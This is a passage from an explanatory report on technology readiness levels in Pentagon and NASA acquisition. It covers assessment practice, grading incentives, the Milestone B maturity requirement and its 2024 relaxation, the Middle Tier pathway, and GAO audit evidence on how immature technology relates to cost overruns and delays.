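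The Pentagon's November 2025 acquisition strategy may close part of this gap. According to GAO, the department intends to use critical technologies and maturation plans to guide and oversee Middle Tier programs. The strategy also suggests that assessments of rapid prototypes could cover only integration, or whether the parts work together. That would be reasonable if the parts had already matured elsewhere, but an assessor would still need a list of them to check.

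### Who does the judging

NASA makes each of its centers responsible for assessments and describes four ways to arrange them. A project can assess itself or arrange an independent peer review, an engineering office can call an outside review, or the center can certify the readiness level. At the Goddard center, the independent panel has three senior engineers and technologists, who bring in specialists when necessary. The developer gives them a diagram of the system, the history of the item under review, the changes from earlier designs and environments, and a proposed readiness level.

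Even an independent panel therefore works mostly from the developer's evidence, but it settles the doubtful cases itself. For example, Goddard assigns TRL 7 to a component that resembles a flight-proven one if the differences are "not expected to affect performance". The designers of the ice vehicle might sincerely expect rubber to behave at −45°C much as it does at −25°C. An outsider with no stake in the answer is more likely to ask for a cold test. Independence helps less when the list of technologies is incomplete, because a panel that grades only the items it receives will miss the tracks unless someone notices them on the diagram.

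Self-assessment also has advantages. The people who built the hardware know its weaknesses best, and they can repeat the exercise often and cheaply. GAO encourages such "knowledge-building" assessments for day-to-day management, partly because they reduce the need for more expensive formal reviews. But it does not consider them sufficient at the start of product development, when officials are about to commit large sums and should want an assessment that fully follows best practices.

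The Navy combined the two approaches for the Next Generation Jammer Low-Band, a pod that aircraft carry to jam enemy radar. In October 2018 it hired two companies to demonstrate prototypes in a relevant environment. Each company assessed its own design, part by part, and in July 2019 an independent Navy team examined those assessments along with further information from the companies. The team concluded that the technology was available. The Navy used this result when choosing its acquisition strategy, so a poor result could still have changed the plan.

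Under the Department of Defense's *Technology Readiness Assessment (TRA) Deskbook* (2009), an independent team of experts conducted the assessment, with formal assessments at Milestones B and C. Under the 2011 rules, the program manager conducts the assessment and the Pentagon's research office reviews it, according to AcqNotes' *Technology Readiness Assessment*, a reference page on defense acquisition. The department's *Technology Readiness Assessment (TRA) Guidance* (2011) requires major programs to send their final report to the assistant secretary for research and engineering, who must give the milestone decision authority an independent assessment.

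The independent review thus became a second opinion. According to GAO's 2020 guide, the law also required the decision authority to certify before Milestone B, based on an independent review, that the technology had worked in a relevant environment. But whoever conducts an assessment also draws up the first list of critical technologies and proposes the first grades. Since 2011, that has been the person who needs the program approved, and the research office has had to find any omissions in a finished report.

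### Disagreement and the temptation to adjust the grade

Inconsistent grading extends beyond the NASA instrument teams that Leete and colleagues reviewed. INCOSE's *NASA Technology Readiness Level Assessment Using a Model Based Systems Engineering Framework*, a paper from a professional society of systems engineers, describes the process that NASA's contractors follow as "often inconsistently applied". A 2014 NASA study of how the whole agency used the levels produced so many findings and clarifications that NASA decided to collect them in a guide. Because this evidence is testimony from practitioners, it establishes that disagreement is common but doesn't show how often two assessors of the same hardware would differ, or by how much.

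Honest disagreement should raise grades about as often as it lowers them, but money can bias them upward. The consultancy ArgonDigital quotes a 2016 draft of GAO's guide as saying that programs win funding by promising high performance and that contractors tend to be too optimistic before they win the contract. Pressure can also come from above. According to Nextgov's *GAO Guide Helps Agencies Tell When Emerging Tech is Primetime Ready* (2016), GAO said assessments should keep managers from "unknowingly accepting or being forced to accept immature technologies". A manager under such pressure may already know that a technology is at TRL 4, but an independent report gives him or her a reason to refuse it.

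A team that wants money to mature a technology has the opposite incentive, to grade it low. NASA's space technology directorate requires its demonstration missions to enter at TRL 5 and finish at TRL 7. A team whose hardware is arguably at TRL 7 already has nothing left to propose, so it does better to call the hardware TRL 5 or 6. Funding also shifts from research programs to flight projects as a technology matures, and a team that announces TRL 6 too soon could lose its research funding before it has secured a flight project's. The claim that teams grade low rests more on this reasoning from the funding rules than on documented examples. Still, a team could be tempted to describe the same hardware as TRL 5 in a research proposal and TRL 6 at a design review.

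Raytheon, a defense contractor, lets its research teams grade their own projects, including some that customers pay for. Technical experts and business leaders then review the grades, and the company can speed up, slow down or end a project in response. An inflated grade may cost Raytheon its own research money, so its leaders have much more reason to look for one than a government program manager who has to reach TRL 6 to win approval.

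## The milestone gate: turning a readiness level into a condition for money

The TRL scale itself contains no rule about funding, so an official who read "TRL 4" in a report could still approve the project. Between 1999 and 2006, the Pentagon and Congress made TRL 6 a legal condition for starting full development of a major weapon. Congress relaxed the condition in December 2024.

### From recommendation to law

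In July 1999 GAO published *Best Practices*, a report on how commercial and military developers bring new technology into products. GAO recommended that the Department of Defense grade technologies on NASA's scale or a similar one, and that a program commit to developing a weapon only when the technologies it needs have reached a high level, comparable to TRL 7. In 2001 a deputy under secretary endorsed the scale for new major programs. Readiness levels thus became part of the department's own procedures, which its leaders could set aside.

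Congress wrote the test into law in the defense act for fiscal 2006. Before granting Milestone B approval to a major program, the milestone decision authority had to certify that the program's technology had worked in a relevant environment. The amendment history in *Major defense acquisition programs*, a copy of the statute on the legal research site Counsel Stack, shows that the law began with seven certifications, six of which officials could waive, and that Congress added three more within the year. Congress has also renumbered the section twice, so older documents cite it as section 2366a or 2366b of title 10 and current ones as section 4252.

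The Weapon Systems Acquisition Reform Act of 2009 made the certification harder to give. The law had not previously specified whose evidence the decision authority should use. The act required an independent review of the technology by the Pentagon's director of defense research and engineering. It also required a preliminary design review and a formal assessment of its results before Milestone B. NASA follows the same order, expecting TRL 6 by the preliminary design review and confirmation afterwards, but as the agency's own recommended practice rather than a statutory requirement.

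The 2009 act also tightened the waiver. Under the law as it stood in January 2024, according to the legal reference site FindLaw, an official could waive the technology certification only by determining that the department would otherwise "be unable to meet critical national security objectives". The official had to send Congress the reasons within 30 days and could not delegate the decision. The 2009 additions required the official to review the program at least once a year until it met the condition. Until then, every budget document for the program had to state prominently that the program had not fully satisfied the law.

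A program could need a waiver for reasons other than immature technology. One that lost its approval after a critical Nunn–McCurdy breach, for example, might be so far along that some conditions for starting development no longer made sense. In 2011 Congress let officials stop the annual reviews for such programs if they explained why meeting the waived condition was no longer practicable and what they had done instead. The notices went to congressional committees, and the law did not require anyone to publish a total, so outsiders can't easily tell how often officials used the waiver or how often they used it for unproven technology.

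### TRL 6 or TRL 7?

The statute requires that "the technology in the program" has been demonstrated in a relevant environment, but it does not mention readiness levels. Both TRL 5 (a brassboard) and TRL 6 (a prototype) use that setting. The word "demonstrated" fits TRL 6 better, but an official who wanted to approve a program at TRL 5 could argue that it meets the requirement.

GAO's 2026 assessment applies a stricter standard than the statute, counting a technology as mature for product development only at TRL 7, after a prototype has worked in an operational environment. Satellites are an exception and count as mature at TRL 6, because testing in space is so difficult. A weapon program can therefore satisfy the statute while GAO still counts its technology as immature.

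The argument for requiring TRL 7 is that a lot can still go wrong after TRL 6. A prototype that has passed tests in a chamber may be smaller than the final product and may never have worked alongside the rest of the system. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to 'struggle' with key weapons development timelines* (2026) quotes GAO's finding that moving up even one level can take several years and gets harder as a technology approaches maturity. If so, a program that passes the gate at TRL 6 may start its development contract with years of technology work left and a full workforce waiting for the results.

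The case for requiring TRL 6 rather than TRL 7 at Milestone B rests on the cost of reaching TRL 7. Mankins estimates that TRL 7 costs far more than TRL 6 for technologies that engineers can test on the ground. TRL 7 also requires prototypes, and building them is much of what Milestone B is supposed to authorize. A warship's prototype is the first ship, so requiring TRL 7 would come close to requiring the ship before approving its construction.

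GAO's exception for satellites makes a single threshold harder to defend. A satellite component at TRL 6 is harder to test than a truck component at the same level, but no less risky. If the difficulty of a test can lower the required level for satellites, the same reasoning extends to some ships and large missiles. An official would do better to ask what a TRL 7 test would reveal about the particular technology, and whether finding that out would cost less before the contract than after it.

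A threshold also gives people a reason to dispute the grade. In an Army missile program that GAO examined in 2026, the Army's program office found some critical technologies less mature than the contractors, Raytheon and Lockheed Martin, had reported. Officials couldn't say for certain why, but suggested the contractors might have interpreted maturity less strictly. GAO found that none of the critical technologies was fully mature, and production was less than two years away.

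### What an official can decide

Suppose the army's driverless ice vehicle reaches Milestone B with its radar at TRL 6 and its rubber tracks still at TRL 4. The maturation plan for the tracks is nine months of cold tests, costing $6 million. The official has five options.

| Decision | What happens to the vehicle | What happens to the rubber tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Full development starts, if late test results show the tracks at TRL 6 after all | They stay in the design |
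| Pass with a waiver (until December 2024) | Full development starts, and the official tells Congress why national security cannot wait | They stay in the design, though nobody has tested them in the cold |
| Delay | The program waits nine months | The team carries out the cold tests |
| Off-ramp | Full development starts with steel tracks and a load of 1.6 tonnes | Research can continue outside the program |
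| Cancel | The program ends | Research can continue if another sponsor pays |

Delay would cost less than it appears to, because the program has not yet hired its full workforce. An off-ramp would cost even less if the army can accept the smaller load, but only the army can decide that, so the official cannot take the off-ramp alone. The waiver would have been hard to justify for a supply vehicle, because it requires a determination about critical national security objectives, and a missed schedule is not enough to support one.

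A refusal at the gate means that the program should not depend on the technology yet, but research on it can continue. If the official chooses steel tracks, engineers can keep flexing rubber in a cold chamber, and the army can fit rubber tracks to a later batch. Treating a low grade as a judgment on the technology itself would end useful research, while approving the rubber tracks because the research is promising would put the whole vehicle at risk.

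In practice, an off-ramp can be hard to distinguish from cancellation, because the program is often the source of funding. GAO found that many programs have no other way to make a technology ready for use in a weapon. For the engineers working on the tracks, an off-ramp without a research budget has the same effect as cancellation.

It is harder to establish whether Milestone B has ever stopped a program because of immature technology. The recent terminations that GAO describes aren't examples. The Army ended the M-10 Booker combat vehicle after more than seven years of development, and the Constellation frigate and the GPS control system had also been in development for years. In each case GAO blamed development problems that had stretched the schedule too far, and the termination came long after the commitment. The XM30's delay at Milestone B isn't an example either, because program officials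 attributed it to production planning.

A gate could also work without a recorded refusal. A manager who expects to fail the review can postpone it, drop the weakest technology or run another test first. The gate should encourage these decisions, but the record doesn't show whether the manager would have made them anyway. Counting refusals would therefore understate the gate's influence, and a high approval rate could come from either a strict gate or one that approves programs regardless of readiness.

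### How the Middle Tier avoids the gate

Congress created the Middle Tier of Acquisition in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2016, according to Federal News Network's *Here are key acquisition provisions in 2025 NDAA*. Middle Tier efforts avoid the Milestone B test because it applies to major defense acquisition programs, and the law excludes them from that category even when they cost as much as the programs in it.

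Under the department's policy, the pathway is for capabilities mature enough to prototype or field within five years, and it is not intended for programs that focus mainly on developing technology. But the policy also allows a program to use the pathway to "accelerate capability maturation" before moving to another one. The policy names no readiness level, and GAO calls its language imprecise. An official could cite one part of it to admit a program at TRL 4 and another part to reject it.

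Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programs entered the pathway with immature technologies. GAO counts TRL 6 as immature, so some of these programs might have passed the statutory test, but those with technologies at TRL 3 or 4 would have failed. GAO also found that programs on the pathway generally start with critical technologies at around TRL 5 or lower.

A program that moves from the Middle Tier to the ordinary pathway at the start of development still needs Milestone B approval. In that case, the rapid effort has served as a long period of technology maturation. A program that moves at the start of production is already past the point where Milestone B would have been. In a 2026 conference paper based on its previous annual assessment, GAO reported that more programs than before planned to leave at production or later, or to start a second Middle Tier effort to field the system.

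The defense act for fiscal 2025 wrote the pathway permanently into title 10 of the U.S. Code and made it easier for programs to stay on it. Once a program has fielded a usable capability, the acquisition chief of its service can let it continue for any number of further periods, each intended to last five years, so program offices no longer have to create a new program for every improved version. This suits a working product that needs upgrades much better than an unproven one, but the fielding requirement should keep most unproven products out.

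### The rules since December 2024

The same act rewrote the Milestone B test. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2025 NDAA* (2025), both chambers had proposed replacing certification requirements with "factors" to streamline approval. The final law combined the House version with a Senate requirement for reasonable estimates of lifetime cost and schedule. Congress made a similar change at Milestone A, where the official had needed a written determination.

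The official amendment notes in the U.S. Code record what Congress took out. The table compares the two versions.

| | Until December 2024 | Since December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration in a relevant environment | The official certifies it, on the basis of an independent review | The official confirms having considered it |
| If the program falls short | The official needs a national security waiver | The section contains no waiver |
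| Report to Congress within 15 days | A summary that names critical technologies not yet demonstrated | A written record of the decision, with explanations on request |
| Later checks | Yearly review and a warning in budget documents for programs with a waiver | Neither, though the official can still rescind approval |
| Delegation | The official could not delegate the certification or waiver | The section contains no such ban |

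The missing waiver does not make the test stricter, because an official no longer needs one. Before approving a program, the official must now confirm that he or she "considered" a list of factors, the second of which is that the technology has been demonstrated in a relevant environment. The more natural reading is that the official can consider the evidence, find it incomplete and approve the program anyway, although one could argue that an official cannot consider a demonstration that never took place.

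Another part of the section supports that reading. There, Congress used stronger wording, writing that the official "shall ensure" that the program has enough information to enter development, that it has made sensible trade-offs and is affordable, and that it has sound plans for production. Congress did not include the demonstration of technology among these requirements.

Streamlining shortened the list only from 20 items to 18. In January 2024 the section contained 20 numbered conditions, including an expired one for satellites and one that applied only to ships. The revised section has 15 factors and three responsibilities. The changes mainly weakened what the official must promise about each item and removed the public admission that a program had not met the standard. An official who approves immature technology today has less to explain than one who did so under a waiver in 2023.

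The fiscal 2026 defense act, signed in December 2025, kept what remained of the certification but removed one factor, which concerned the work of the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a panel of senior officers that reviews military needs. PolicyRisk's *Major Defense Acquisition Programs*, an unofficial copy of the law updated in April 2026, still lists demonstration in a relevant environment as the second of 14 factors.

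Other parts of the act put more weight on speed. The law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, says that Congress redefined "best value" to include the delivery schedule alongside cost, quality and technical capability. The act also requires the Secretary of Defense to ensure that the acquisition system provides equipment "expeditiously", though as cost-effectively as practicable. So when a decision authority considers a nine-month delay for cold tests, prompt delivery is now a goal set by law.

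The Pentagon's November 2025 acquisition strategy aims to field technology faster than adversaries do, but it also says that technology readiness assessments should inform risk management in every program, including those on the Middle Tier. How much this matters will depend on whether a poor assessment can delay funding or is only recorded as a risk.

In July 2026, GAO recommended that acquisition policy require programs that are intended for rapid delivery and combine several technologies to start "with only technologies considered mature" or develop the immature ones separately. This would bring back a firmer condition and apply it to the pathway that never had one. The department agreed, but GAO lists the recommendation as open because GAO has not confirmed that the department has acted.

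If the department carries out the recommendation, a rapid prototype could face a stricter rule than a conventional weapon at Milestone B. But the recommendation does not name a level. GAO means TRL 7 by "mature", while the department could write a policy that requires only TRL 6 and still say it had complied.

### Do gates slow delivery?

Critics of gates point out that a major program now takes 12 years on average, and that soldiers rely on older equipment in the meantime. Cost growth against a baseline doesn't capture this harm. A program that spends four extra years maturing its technology and then meets every target looks successful by that measure, even though soldiers waited four more years for the weapon.

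Gates can also lock in old decisions. To set a baseline at Milestone B, officials have to settle what the weapon must do. Engineers then spend a decade meeting those requirements while the threat changes. GAO itself warns that this approach can deliver a system that is already obsolete. A technology left out of the design because it was immature at the review may be routine by the time the weapon arrives.

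This is worse when the decision is rare. If a service expects one new vehicle in 20 years, everyone with a promising idea will try to get it into that vehicle, because the next chance may come after they retire. A strict gate raises the stakes of a single review without giving anyone a second chance. Some legislators would rather accept more failures. As introduced, a House bill published by Congress.wiki called for a system that encourages "risk-taking, collaboration, and learning through failure", with repeated rounds of design and testing to expose bad solutions early.

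GAO agrees with much of this criticism but rejects the conclusion that programs should start with immature technology. It recommends short cycles that begin with a minimum viable product, an initial set of capabilities useful enough to field. Requirements change as engineers learn what works. Managers repeatedly ask whether the product still justifies further investment, rather than only measuring progress against a baseline from years earlier. They remove immature technology from the program so that it can be developed on its own schedule, and add it to a later version when it is ready.

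With this approach, the army would field a first batch of ice vehicles on steel tracks with the 1.6-tonne load. A separate team would test rubber tracks in the cold, and the chassis would accept either kind. If the rubber held, the second batch would use it and carry two tonnes. The readiness test would apply to each version instead of once to the whole program, so if the rubber cracked, only the upgrade would be delayed and the army would still have working vehicles.

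GAO concludes that Middle Tier programs, which skip the gate, are not delivering usable equipment faster. One of them, an engine replacement for the B-52 bomber, is now expected to take 14 years from its start as a rapid program. The F-15EX fighter entered the pathway with its critical technologies at TRL 7 or higher and reached full-rate production within five years. The comparison is imperfect because the F-15EX is a new version of an aircraft that has flown since the 1970s, and programs with hard technical problems would probably take longer on any pathway. Still, it counts against the claim that the Milestone B test was the main cause of delays in weapons programs.

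GAO's alternative has had little testing in defense. Of 23 Middle Tier programs, 14 told GAO they did not intend to develop a minimum viable product. The evidence for GAO's approach comes mainly from 14 leading companies, which GAO chose partly for their record of innovation and financial success, so it doesn't show how many other companies did the same and failed. The companies GAO studied could also choose which products to make, whereas a military service that needs a hypersonic missile has no slower version to field first. If the heat shield is immature, removing it from the program leaves nothing to deliver.

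Developing technologies separately also brings back the handoff problem that Sadin devised the scale to solve. A January 2026 Pentagon memorandum partly blamed the department's difficulties on a linear model of technology development. It directed the chief technology officer to align the department's innovation organizations so that new technology reaches the forces quickly. Unless those organizations get enough money to take a technology to TRL 6 or 7, its developers will still do best to find a large program willing to include it early.

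## What the audits found: readiness at the start and later cost and delay

Congress's auditors have claimed since 1999 that programs that commit to immature technology overrun more and deliver later than programs that wait. They have tested this several times, with different samples and definitions of "mature", and each time the programs that started with mature technology overran less on average. The size of the difference is much less certain, because very few programs have started with mature technology. A difference in averages also doesn't by itself show that immaturity caused the overruns.

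### The 1999 comparison of 23 technologies

The earliest evidence comes from GAO's *Best Practices* (1999), the report that urged the Pentagon to adopt the TRL scale. The auditors studied 23 technologies from six companies and five weapon programs. They asked the manager of each technology what TRL it had reached when it entered product development, and the answers ranged from 2 to 9. They then looked at how the products had turned out.

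GAO found that products whose key technologies were at TRL 6 to 8 at launch had met their cost, schedule and performance targets or were on course to do so. All of the commercial technologies and a few of the military ones were in this range. Weapon programs that accepted technologies at TRL 5 or lower had large increases in cost and schedule, partly because of problems with those technologies. An extreme case was the Army's brilliant antiarmor submunition, a small guided weapon for destroying tanks, whose key technologies were at TRL 2 and 3 when development began. Its cost grew by 88 percent and its schedule by 62 percent, and GAO named the technologies as a main contributor.

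The successful developers had often waited a long time. Ford worked on voice-activated controls for ten years and brought them to TRL 8 before putting them in the 1999 Jaguar. Hughes put off developing a new satellite until its solar cells were ready, which took more than ten years. Others changed the product instead. When a new weapon ejection system for the Virginia class submarine failed to mature, the Navy used an existing one. The Army's Comanche helicopter had no such fallback, because it was required to have advanced sensors and avionics that were still immature.

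This study illustrates the claim, but it can't show how often immature technology leads to an overrun, because GAO selected the sample by outcome. It chose companies known for developing advanced products quickly, and it deliberately chose some weapon programs that had run into trouble and some that had not. The managers also graded their technologies in hindsight, so a manager whose program had gone badly may have remembered the technology as less mature than it seemed at the time. The 23 technologies came from only 11 companies and programs, so they aren't all separate pieces of evidence. Several immature technologies in one helicopter, for example, share a single overrun.

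Comparing companies to the Pentagon is also a problem because leading companies launched products after they had finished developing the technology, while the Pentagon launched weapon programs with technology development still under way. The auditors acknowledged this and judged that a commercial launch corresponded to the start of engineering and manufacturing development or later. The Air Force Research Laboratory already accepted TRL 6 at the start of a weapon program and TRL 7 at the start of engineering and manufacturing development. That helps explain why GAO recommended TRL 7 for the commitment to full development, even though products in its sample had succeeded with technologies at TRL 6.

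One of the study's good examples, the Marine Corps's Advanced Amphibious Assault Vehicle (later renamed the Expeditionary Fighting Vehicle), had avoided problems with its key technologies as of 1999. By 2006 its estimated cost had risen from $8.1 billion to $11.1 billion for the same 1,025 vehicles, according to GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2006). Technology may not have caused the increase, but the case shows that it is risky to count a program as a success before it has finished.

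### The annual comparisons of the mid-2000s

In 2003, GAO began assessing weapon programs every year, which gave it larger samples and a common way of measuring cost growth. *Defense Acquisitions* (2005) covered 54 programs, and the 2006 edition covered 52, with a combined cost of about $850 billion. Program offices reported the TRL of each critical technology. The auditors called a program mature if every critical technology had reached TRL 7 by the start of development, or TRL 6 for satellites. They compared each program's latest cost estimate with its first full estimate, normally from Milestone B, with both adjusted for inflation.

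In 2006, GAO reported that development costs had grown by an average of 4.8 percent in programs that began with mature technologies and 34.9 percent in programs that did not. The total cost of each unit, including production, had risen by less than 1 percent in the first group and by nearly 27 percent in the second.

The Pentagon objected that its policy required only the equivalent of TRL 6, so the auditors repeated the comparison with that lower standard. The table applies both sets of results to a program with an initial development estimate of $1 billion.

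| Level required to count as mature | Growth if mature | Growth if immature | Final cost if mature | Final cost if immature | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRL 7 | 4.8% | 34.9% | $1,048 million | $1,349 million | $301 million |
| TRL 6 | 18.8% | 34.6% | $1,188 million | $1,346 million | $158 million |

With the lower standard, the difference falls by almost half. A rough calculation suggests why. Of the 30 programs whose starting maturity GAO could assess, 10 percent met the TRL 7 standard and 23 percent met the TRL 6 standard, which works out to three programs and seven programs. Four programs had therefore reached TRL 6 but not TRL 7. If the cost comparison used the same 30 programs and counted them equally, average growth for those four was:

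(7 × 18.8 − 3 × 4.8) ÷ 4 ≈ 29 percent

Programs that had not reached TRL 6 averaged 34.6 percent cost growth, so maturing technologies only to TRL 6 would have brought only a small improvement. This casts doubt on the Milestone B test, which Congress had just written into law at the equivalent of TRL 6. But the calculation is only a guide, because the auditors gave more weight to expensive programs and did not state how many programs the cost comparison included.

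The small number of mature programs is a more serious problem. If three programs averaged 4.8 percent growth, a fourth that overran by 60 percent would raise the average to about 19 percent, so a single bad result could have removed much of the advantage of starting mature. The 34.9 percent figure comes from a larger group, so one ordinary program would affect it less, but two enormous ones may have strongly influenced it.

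The Joint Strike Fighter, now called the F-35, and Future Combat Systems, a set of connected Army vehicles, sensors and weapons, both began with immature technologies. They made up more than half of the total cost of the 26 programs for which GAO had complete data on cost, schedule and quantity. For unit costs, GAO also published simple averages, which give small and large programs the same weight. By this measure, unit costs rose by 2.8 percent in the mature group and 19.8 percent in the immature group. The difference is 17 percentage points, compared with about 26 in the weighted averages, so the two large programs can't account for all of it.

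Timing probably biased the comparison in the other direction. The auditors separately examined 29 programs that had completed development and found that development costs had risen by 28.3 percent, with more than two thirds of the increase coming after the critical design review. In 2006, another 16 programs in development had not yet reached that review, and all had started with immature technologies. The Pentagon planned to spend about $142 billion on developing them. If they followed the same pattern, most of their cost growth was still to come, and the final figure for immature programs would have been higher than 34.9 percent.

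The readiness levels were also uncertain. In most cases, GAO did not verify a program office's list of critical technologies or the levels the office had assigned them. GAO warned that a detailed review might change either, and that it was not always possible to reconstruct a technology's maturity years after the decision. A program that left its least mature technology off the list could have ended up in the mature group. Random mistakes of this kind would make the two groups look more alike, so the real difference could be larger than the reported one. But if offices with large overruns were more willing to admit that their technology had been immature, the reported difference could be too large.

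GAO's 2007 assessment reported almost the same figures as the previous year's, with cost increases of 2.6 percent for programs that began with mature technologies and 32.3 percent for the others. Weapon programs last many years, so the two assessments cover many of the same programs, and the second adds less evidence than an independent study would.

GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2008) found that major programs in the fiscal 2007 portfolio were costing 26 percent more than their first estimates, compared with 6 percent in 2000. Pentagon policy had encouraged programs since 2003 to mature their technology before starting development. Most programs hadn't followed it, so the cost growth doesn't show that the policy failed. In the 2006 assessment, 10 percent of programs had mature technologies at the start of development, 43 percent at the design review and 67 percent when production began.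 Most were still finishing their technology when they were supposed to be designing the weapon.

### Statistical tests in 2018 and 2019

With so few programs, large differences in average growth can arise by chance. GAO first tested whether the differences were statistically significant in its 2018 assessment, using 15 programs, and added two more in 2019. The sample excluded ships. All 17 programs had completed system development, held a critical design review and started production, which largely avoids the problem of judging programs before their costs have grown.

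The auditors recorded which of eight recommended practices each program had followed. For each practice, they compared the average growth of programs that had followed it with that of programs that hadn't, and tested the difference at 90 percent confidence. In 2019, the difference was statistically significant for two practices at the start of development: having every critical technology close to its final form and demonstrated in a relevant environment (approximately TRL 6), and completing the preliminary design review. GAO reported the following averages.

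| Practice completed before development began | Cost change if followed | Cost change if not | Schedule growth if followed | Schedule growth if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical technologies at about TRL 6 | −5.4% | +24.0% | +21.5% | +42.8% |
| Preliminary design review | −0.5% | +65.6% | +33.5% | +80.5% |

A program with an initial estimate of $1 billion would end up costing $946 million if it started with its technologies at TRL 6, the recommended level, and $1.24 billion if it did not. The difference of $294 million is close to the 2006 figure for TRL 7. A program that expected to deliver in ten years would still be more than two years late if it started with its technologies at TRL 6, and more than four years late if it did not.

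These results favor the standard in the Milestone B law more than GAO's own. In 2006, TRL 6 appeared to bring little benefit unless a program went on to TRL 7. In 2018 and 2019, TRL 6 was associated with a large benefit, while TRL 7 was not among the practices that passed the test. TRL 7 may still be useful. Fewer than half of the programs in the wider 2019 assessment had reached it before development, and if only one or two of the 17 had, the auditors would have had almost nothing to compare. But the case for requiring TRL 7 rests mainly on the older, less rigorous comparison.

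Holding the preliminary design review before development was associated with an even larger difference in cost than technology readiness was. At this review, engineers check that the design as a whole can meet its requirements, which they can't learn from testing each technology separately. Only 19 of 38 programs in the wider assessment had held it before development, although the law normally requires this. A careful program office is likely to both mature its technologies and hold the review early, and GAO tested each practice separately, so its figures can't show how much either one contributed.

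The tests also used a 90 percent confidence level, so a practice that makes no difference has a one in ten chance of appearing to matter. If none of the eight practices had any effect, an auditor should still expect about one false result for cost and another for schedule. In 2018, programs that had released at least 90 percent of their design drawings by the critical design review had significantly lower growth. In 2019, after the auditors added two programs, the difference was no longer significant. The other two practices that were significant in 2018 remained so in 2019, but the two analyses covered largely the same programs. GAO called the analysis exploratory and warned that the sample was small and the programs unusual.

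Individual programs also varied widely. The F-35 and the FAB-T satellite communications terminals both started development with technologies that were little more than laboratory breadboards. By 2019 the F-35's costs had grown by 51 percent and FAB-T's by 31 percent, and their actual or expected operational dates had slipped by more than five years and eight years, respectively. Of 12 programs that had not held the required system reviews before development, three had cost growth of more than 55 percent, but the Air Force's KC-46 tanker had become 16 percent cheaper and the Joint Light Tactical Vehicle 5 percent cheaper. An official deciding on one program can't assume that its costs will follow the average.

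The auditors planned to continue the analysis as more programs entered production, which would have made the results more reliable. For the 2026 annual assessment, which had a different emphasis, GAO asked 48 programs whether they followed the methods of leading companies, such as fielding a minimum viable product, signing agreements with users, and keeping a digital model of the product that updates with real data. GAO's description of its methods doesn't include a statistical test of whether programs with mature technologies had lower growth.

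### The Middle Tier programs in 2026

The July 2026 assessment instead tracks programs on the Middle Tier of Acquisition, including the 18 of 40 that entered with immature technologies between 2018 and 2025. GAO reports that seven of eight programs now on the pathway still have immature technologies that need more development before fielding. Nine programs that entered since 2018 with several immature technologies had made limited progress in maturing them.

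The counting method affects how to read these figures. Each program office listed in a questionnaire its critical technologies, their current TRLs and the TRLs it expected by the end of the effort. For programs that had already left the pathway, the auditors took the starting levels from earlier assessments and looked up what had happened since. They used the same standard of maturity as in 2006.

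GAO's chart of their progress shows each program's lowest TRL at the start and at the latest review. This follows NASA's weakest-link rule, but it doesn't show how much work remains. On such a chart, the Army's XM30, with two of its 16 technologies immature, would look the same as a vehicle with all 16 immature at the same level. If a team brought nine of its ten technologies to maturity and the tenth stayed at TRL 5, the chart would show no progress.

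The chart leaves out two programs that had a single critical technology, because the auditors were interested in programs that combine several. That may also explain why they describe eight programs as "currently on the pathway" when 23 costly programs were using it. Eleven programs named no critical technologies at the start. If all 11 are among the 40, then 18 of the 29 programs that did name technologies began with immature ones, which is 62 percent rather than 45 percent.

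Several programs with immature technologies have since fallen behind. Two hypersonic weapons, the Air Force's Hypersonic Attack Cruise Missile and the Navy's Conventional Prompt Strike, have each delayed moving to the next stage by at least a year. But combined costs for the 16 Middle Tier programs that GAO reviewed in both 2025 and 2026 fell by about 1 percent. These figures cover only the current effort on the pathway. Many programs plan follow-on efforts, and if they postpone difficult work to a later stage, its cost won't appear yet.

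The auditors contrast these programs with the F-15EX, which started with mature technologies and reached full-rate production within five years. But the F-15EX was also a new version of an old aircraft, and it used the rapid fielding branch of the pathway, while many of the other programs were building prototypes. Even on the fielding branch, only one of four programs that entered since 2018 has fully moved into production. A better test would compare how often programs that started with mature technologies and programs that started with immature ones delivered something usable within five years, preferably among programs of similar difficulty.

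GAO's average delivery time for major programs has risen to just over 12 years. This average covers conventional programs and leaves out six that have yet to set new delivery dates, most of them because of long delays. The 43 programs that have already delivered took an average of 132 months (11 years), and another 17 that have not delivered expect to take an average of 149 months (a little over 12 years). The average for all 60 is about 11.4 years, so the 12-year figure seems to describe the programs still waiting to deliver. It will probably rise further, because eight programs have delayed important tests or reviews without changing their delivery dates.

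The 11-year average is close to the 2006 figure, an average expected delivery time of 131 months for the 26 programs with complete data. The two averages are not strictly comparable, because they cover different weapons and the 2006 figure included programs that had not finished. Still, there is little sign that the Milestone B test made major programs much faster or slower. Neither average separates programs by readiness, so a 12-year delivery time is not in itself evidence that immature technology causes delay.

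### NASA's portfolio and spacecraft delays

NASA should be a useful comparison because it expects critical technologies to reach TRL 6 by the preliminary design review and sets the baseline soon afterward. Its recent results look better than the Pentagon's. GAO found that three of the 18 major projects in development in 2026 had gone over budget in the past year, by a total of $501.4 million, and two had fallen behind schedule, by a total of two months.

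Between the 2025 and 2026 assessments, the projects' cumulative cost overruns rose from $4.4 billion to nearly $4.7 billion, and their cumulative delays rose from 13.1 years to 14 years. These changes don't match the figures for the past year, presumably because projects enter and leave the portfolio. When a project launches, its past overruns drop out of the total, so the total can fall even if no project improves.

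The Orion crew capsule accounts for most of the combined overrun, and the other 17 projects account for about $1.2 billion. If an auditor split the 18 projects by whether they had reached TRL 6 by the preliminary design review, the group containing Orion would almost certainly look worse, even if Orion's troubles had nothing to do with its technology. The auditor would have to publish the result with and without Orion, or count the projects that overran instead of adding up the dollars.

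Future comparisons will be even harder because the same totals will include delays caused by immature technology and delays caused by staff cuts and changed plans. NASA lost 4,000 civil servants in 2025, nearly 22 percent of its workforce, and officials from 25 of its 36 major projects told GAO that the cuts had affected their work. In early 2026, the agency also changed its plans for several moon missions and paused three related projects.

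Data on individual projects are more informative than portfolio totals. Dubos, Saleh and Braun (2008) compared schedule slips in past space programs by starting TRL and found that less mature technology went with longer delays. They proposed that managers use this relationship to set schedule margins, with more spare time for a technology at TRL 4 than for one at TRL 6. This treats readiness as a matter of degree instead of pass or fail, so a mission that has to use an immature instrument could go ahead with a later launch date, as long as the baseline schedule included the extra time.

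## Does immature technology cause the overruns? Rival explanations and four programs

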